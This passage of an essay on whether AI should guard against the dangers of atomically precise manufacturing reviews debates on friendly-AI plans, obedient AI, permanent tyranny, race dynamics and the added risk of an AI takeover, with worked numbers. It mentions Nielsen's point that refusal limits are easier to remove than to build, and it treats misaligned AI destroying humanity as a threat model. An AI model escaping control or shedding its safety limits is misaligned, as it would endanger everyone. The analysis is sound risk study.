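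Given the second reason, a cautious team would never have been sure enough to switch on its AI, so its work would have been pointless, while a team that switched it on anyway would have been reckless. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* distinguishes problems that company leaders and politicians can understand from problems they cannot. Leaders will probably hold back an AI with a problem they understand until researchers have solved it. Solving it may then do harm by bringing forward the release of an AI that still has problems they don't understand. An AI built to control APM could have a problem of this second kind, such as a mistaken idea of what counts as protecting people.

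One commenter answered that the first four problems would arise no matter who built a superintelligence. A large international project would also have to choose the AI's values, might miss hidden flaws and would give some people enormous power. In the commenter's view, MIRI's plan was very bad, but critics had to show that another plan was better. The commenter also doubted that MIRI's plan had encouraged rivals much, since DeepMind chose a completely different technical approach and its founders probably did not expect MIRI to succeed.

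Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI while people used genetic methods, such as embryo selection, to produce more exceptionally intelligent researchers. The commenter replied that existing geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that more of them would probably bring the same result sooner. This is a serious objection to the genetic methods, but not to delaying AI.

On the Alignment Forum's copy of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, another commenter said that nobody should build a superintelligence, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Wei Dai objected that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless, so several groups could follow this advice at once, each certain that it was the responsible one. He also compared AI with cryptography, where researchers have broken systems with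 published security proofs because the proofs rested on a false assumption. Those systems are much simpler than a superintelligence, and thousands of experts had been free to check them. The commenter replied that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure, so others' mistakes do not prove that nobody can know when a system is safe.

Wei Dai's argument is the stronger one for a small, secret team, whose work could not get nearly as much scrutiny as cryptography does. It is weaker against a slow public project that many outsiders could inspect. But such a project would be very unlikely to win a race, so it would not suit someone who wants AI quickly because APM is coming.

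### An AI that does what it is told

Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that even a perfectly obedient AI would not solve the problem, because deep scientific understanding gives people the power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, but it also helped make nuclear weapons possible. An AI that greatly speeds up research would therefore help people do terrible things too, and some of the knowledge it uncovered might be easy for a small group to use.

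Developers can train an AI to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks removing such limits is far easier than creating them. He compares an elaborate safety scheme to a soup with 123 ingredients that is deadly if the cook gets any one of them slightly wrong. The underlying ideas also spread and become cheaper to use. If a careful company learns how to build a superintelligence, a dictator's engineers can eventually build one too, with very different limits. Every such system would have to stay safe forever, and ensuring that would seem to require watching everyone.

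Nielsen adds that work on alignment can speed up AI. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was so easy to provoke into posting abuse that the company withdrew it within a day of its launch in 2016. Later chatbots became popular partly because researchers had made them behave better, and their success attracted investment. Nielsen describes himself as torn and does not conclude that people should stop this work, since nobody could build a safe system without it.

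One possible answer is to instruct AI systems not to develop technologies that institutions cannot handle. Someone would have to predict which technologies those are, which is sometimes possible. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered fission. But the instruction would restrain only people who chose to give it.

For APM, Nielsen's argument depends on what equipment people have. Today a copied AI could give a terrorist group designs for molecular machines but not the equipment to make them, and the group would still have to do years of difficult experiments. Once unrestricted nanofactories existed, a group that had stolen one could ask its AI to design a weapon and then build it. An obedient AI could therefore make APM more dangerous at the time when the world needed protection from it.

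### Rule without opposition

Keeping the strongest AI in a few hands would reduce that danger but increase the danger of tyranny. Every dictator so far has needed the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI could replace soldiers, police and officials, and nanofactories could replace workers and foreign suppliers. A small group with both could rule without anyone else's cooperation, so strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten it.

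Such a regime could also survive its rulers' quarrels and deaths, because obedient AI systems could enforce a succession plan or keep carrying out a dead ruler's orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about treaties that nobody can later undo, and their warning would also apply to a dictator's constitution.

Scott Alexander is less worried about who controls an aligned superintelligence. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that dictators persecute people because they fear revolt, and that nobody could revolt against someone with a superintelligence. Fear of revolt may explain why some dictators persecute people, but others have done so out of hatred or ideology. A ruler who didn't fear revolt would have less reason to oppress people, but also less reason to keep them alive.

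*a* has to include the chance of permanent tyranny, which could arise even if the AI does exactly what its makers want. If there is a 10% chance that AI is misaligned and destroys humanity, and a 5% chance of permanent tyranny in the remaining cases, *a* is 14.5%. An aligned AI could end the danger of a war fought with APM by letting one side win permanently, which would look like a success if we counted only wars.

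### "It will be built anyway"

Defenders of AI reply that using it to guard against APM adds little to the risk from AI. Companies are already building advanced AI to make money and governments want it for defence, so people will face most of *a* whatever they decide about nanofactories, and may as well use the AI they get. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow within the next four years, and he points out that not using AI while others do would also carry risks.

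This is a good reply to anyone who would reject every use of AI. If capable models exist anyway, using them to check design files for known weapons would add very little danger. But the reply also means that APM is not a reason to build AI, since whatever protection AI can give is coming anyway.

How people build AI also affects how dangerous it is. Christiano's coin flip applies to AI developed as fast as possible, and he hopes the real risk is much lower because people will be more careful. Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because it suggests that human choices make no difference.

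The belief that AI is inevitable can also help make it so. When researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said the company understood the danger but raced because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that such races greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, raise the chance of nuclear war and make safety research less likely to succeed. AI Impacts, a research group, questions whether the situation is a race, since going faster may not be in a competitor's own interest.

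Suppose a country values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 60 and a catastrophe at zero. If both countries are careful, each has an equal chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so the expected value for each is 72. A country that races while the other stays careful is sure to win if there is no catastrophe, but it gains by racing only if the risk of catastrophe is below 28%. If it fears that the rival would rule forever and values that outcome at zero, racing is worthwhile at any risk below 55%. The fear of permanent domination can therefore lead a government to accept a much greater danger from AI. An agreement that no single country will control AI and APM together might do more to slow the race than another warning about extinction.

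Even if AI is inevitable, people could choose not to give it control of nanofactories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI carries a 15% risk even without that control and APM carries a 2% risk. An AI that ran every nanofactory and a worldwide shield might remove nine-tenths of the APM risk, which would lower the combined risk by about 1.5 percentage points. If its new powers raised the risk of an AI takeover by three points, people would be worse off. Limited tools that only check designs and search for hidden factories might remove 0.9 points of risk and add 0.1. The same comparison applies to any proposal to give AI more power over APM.
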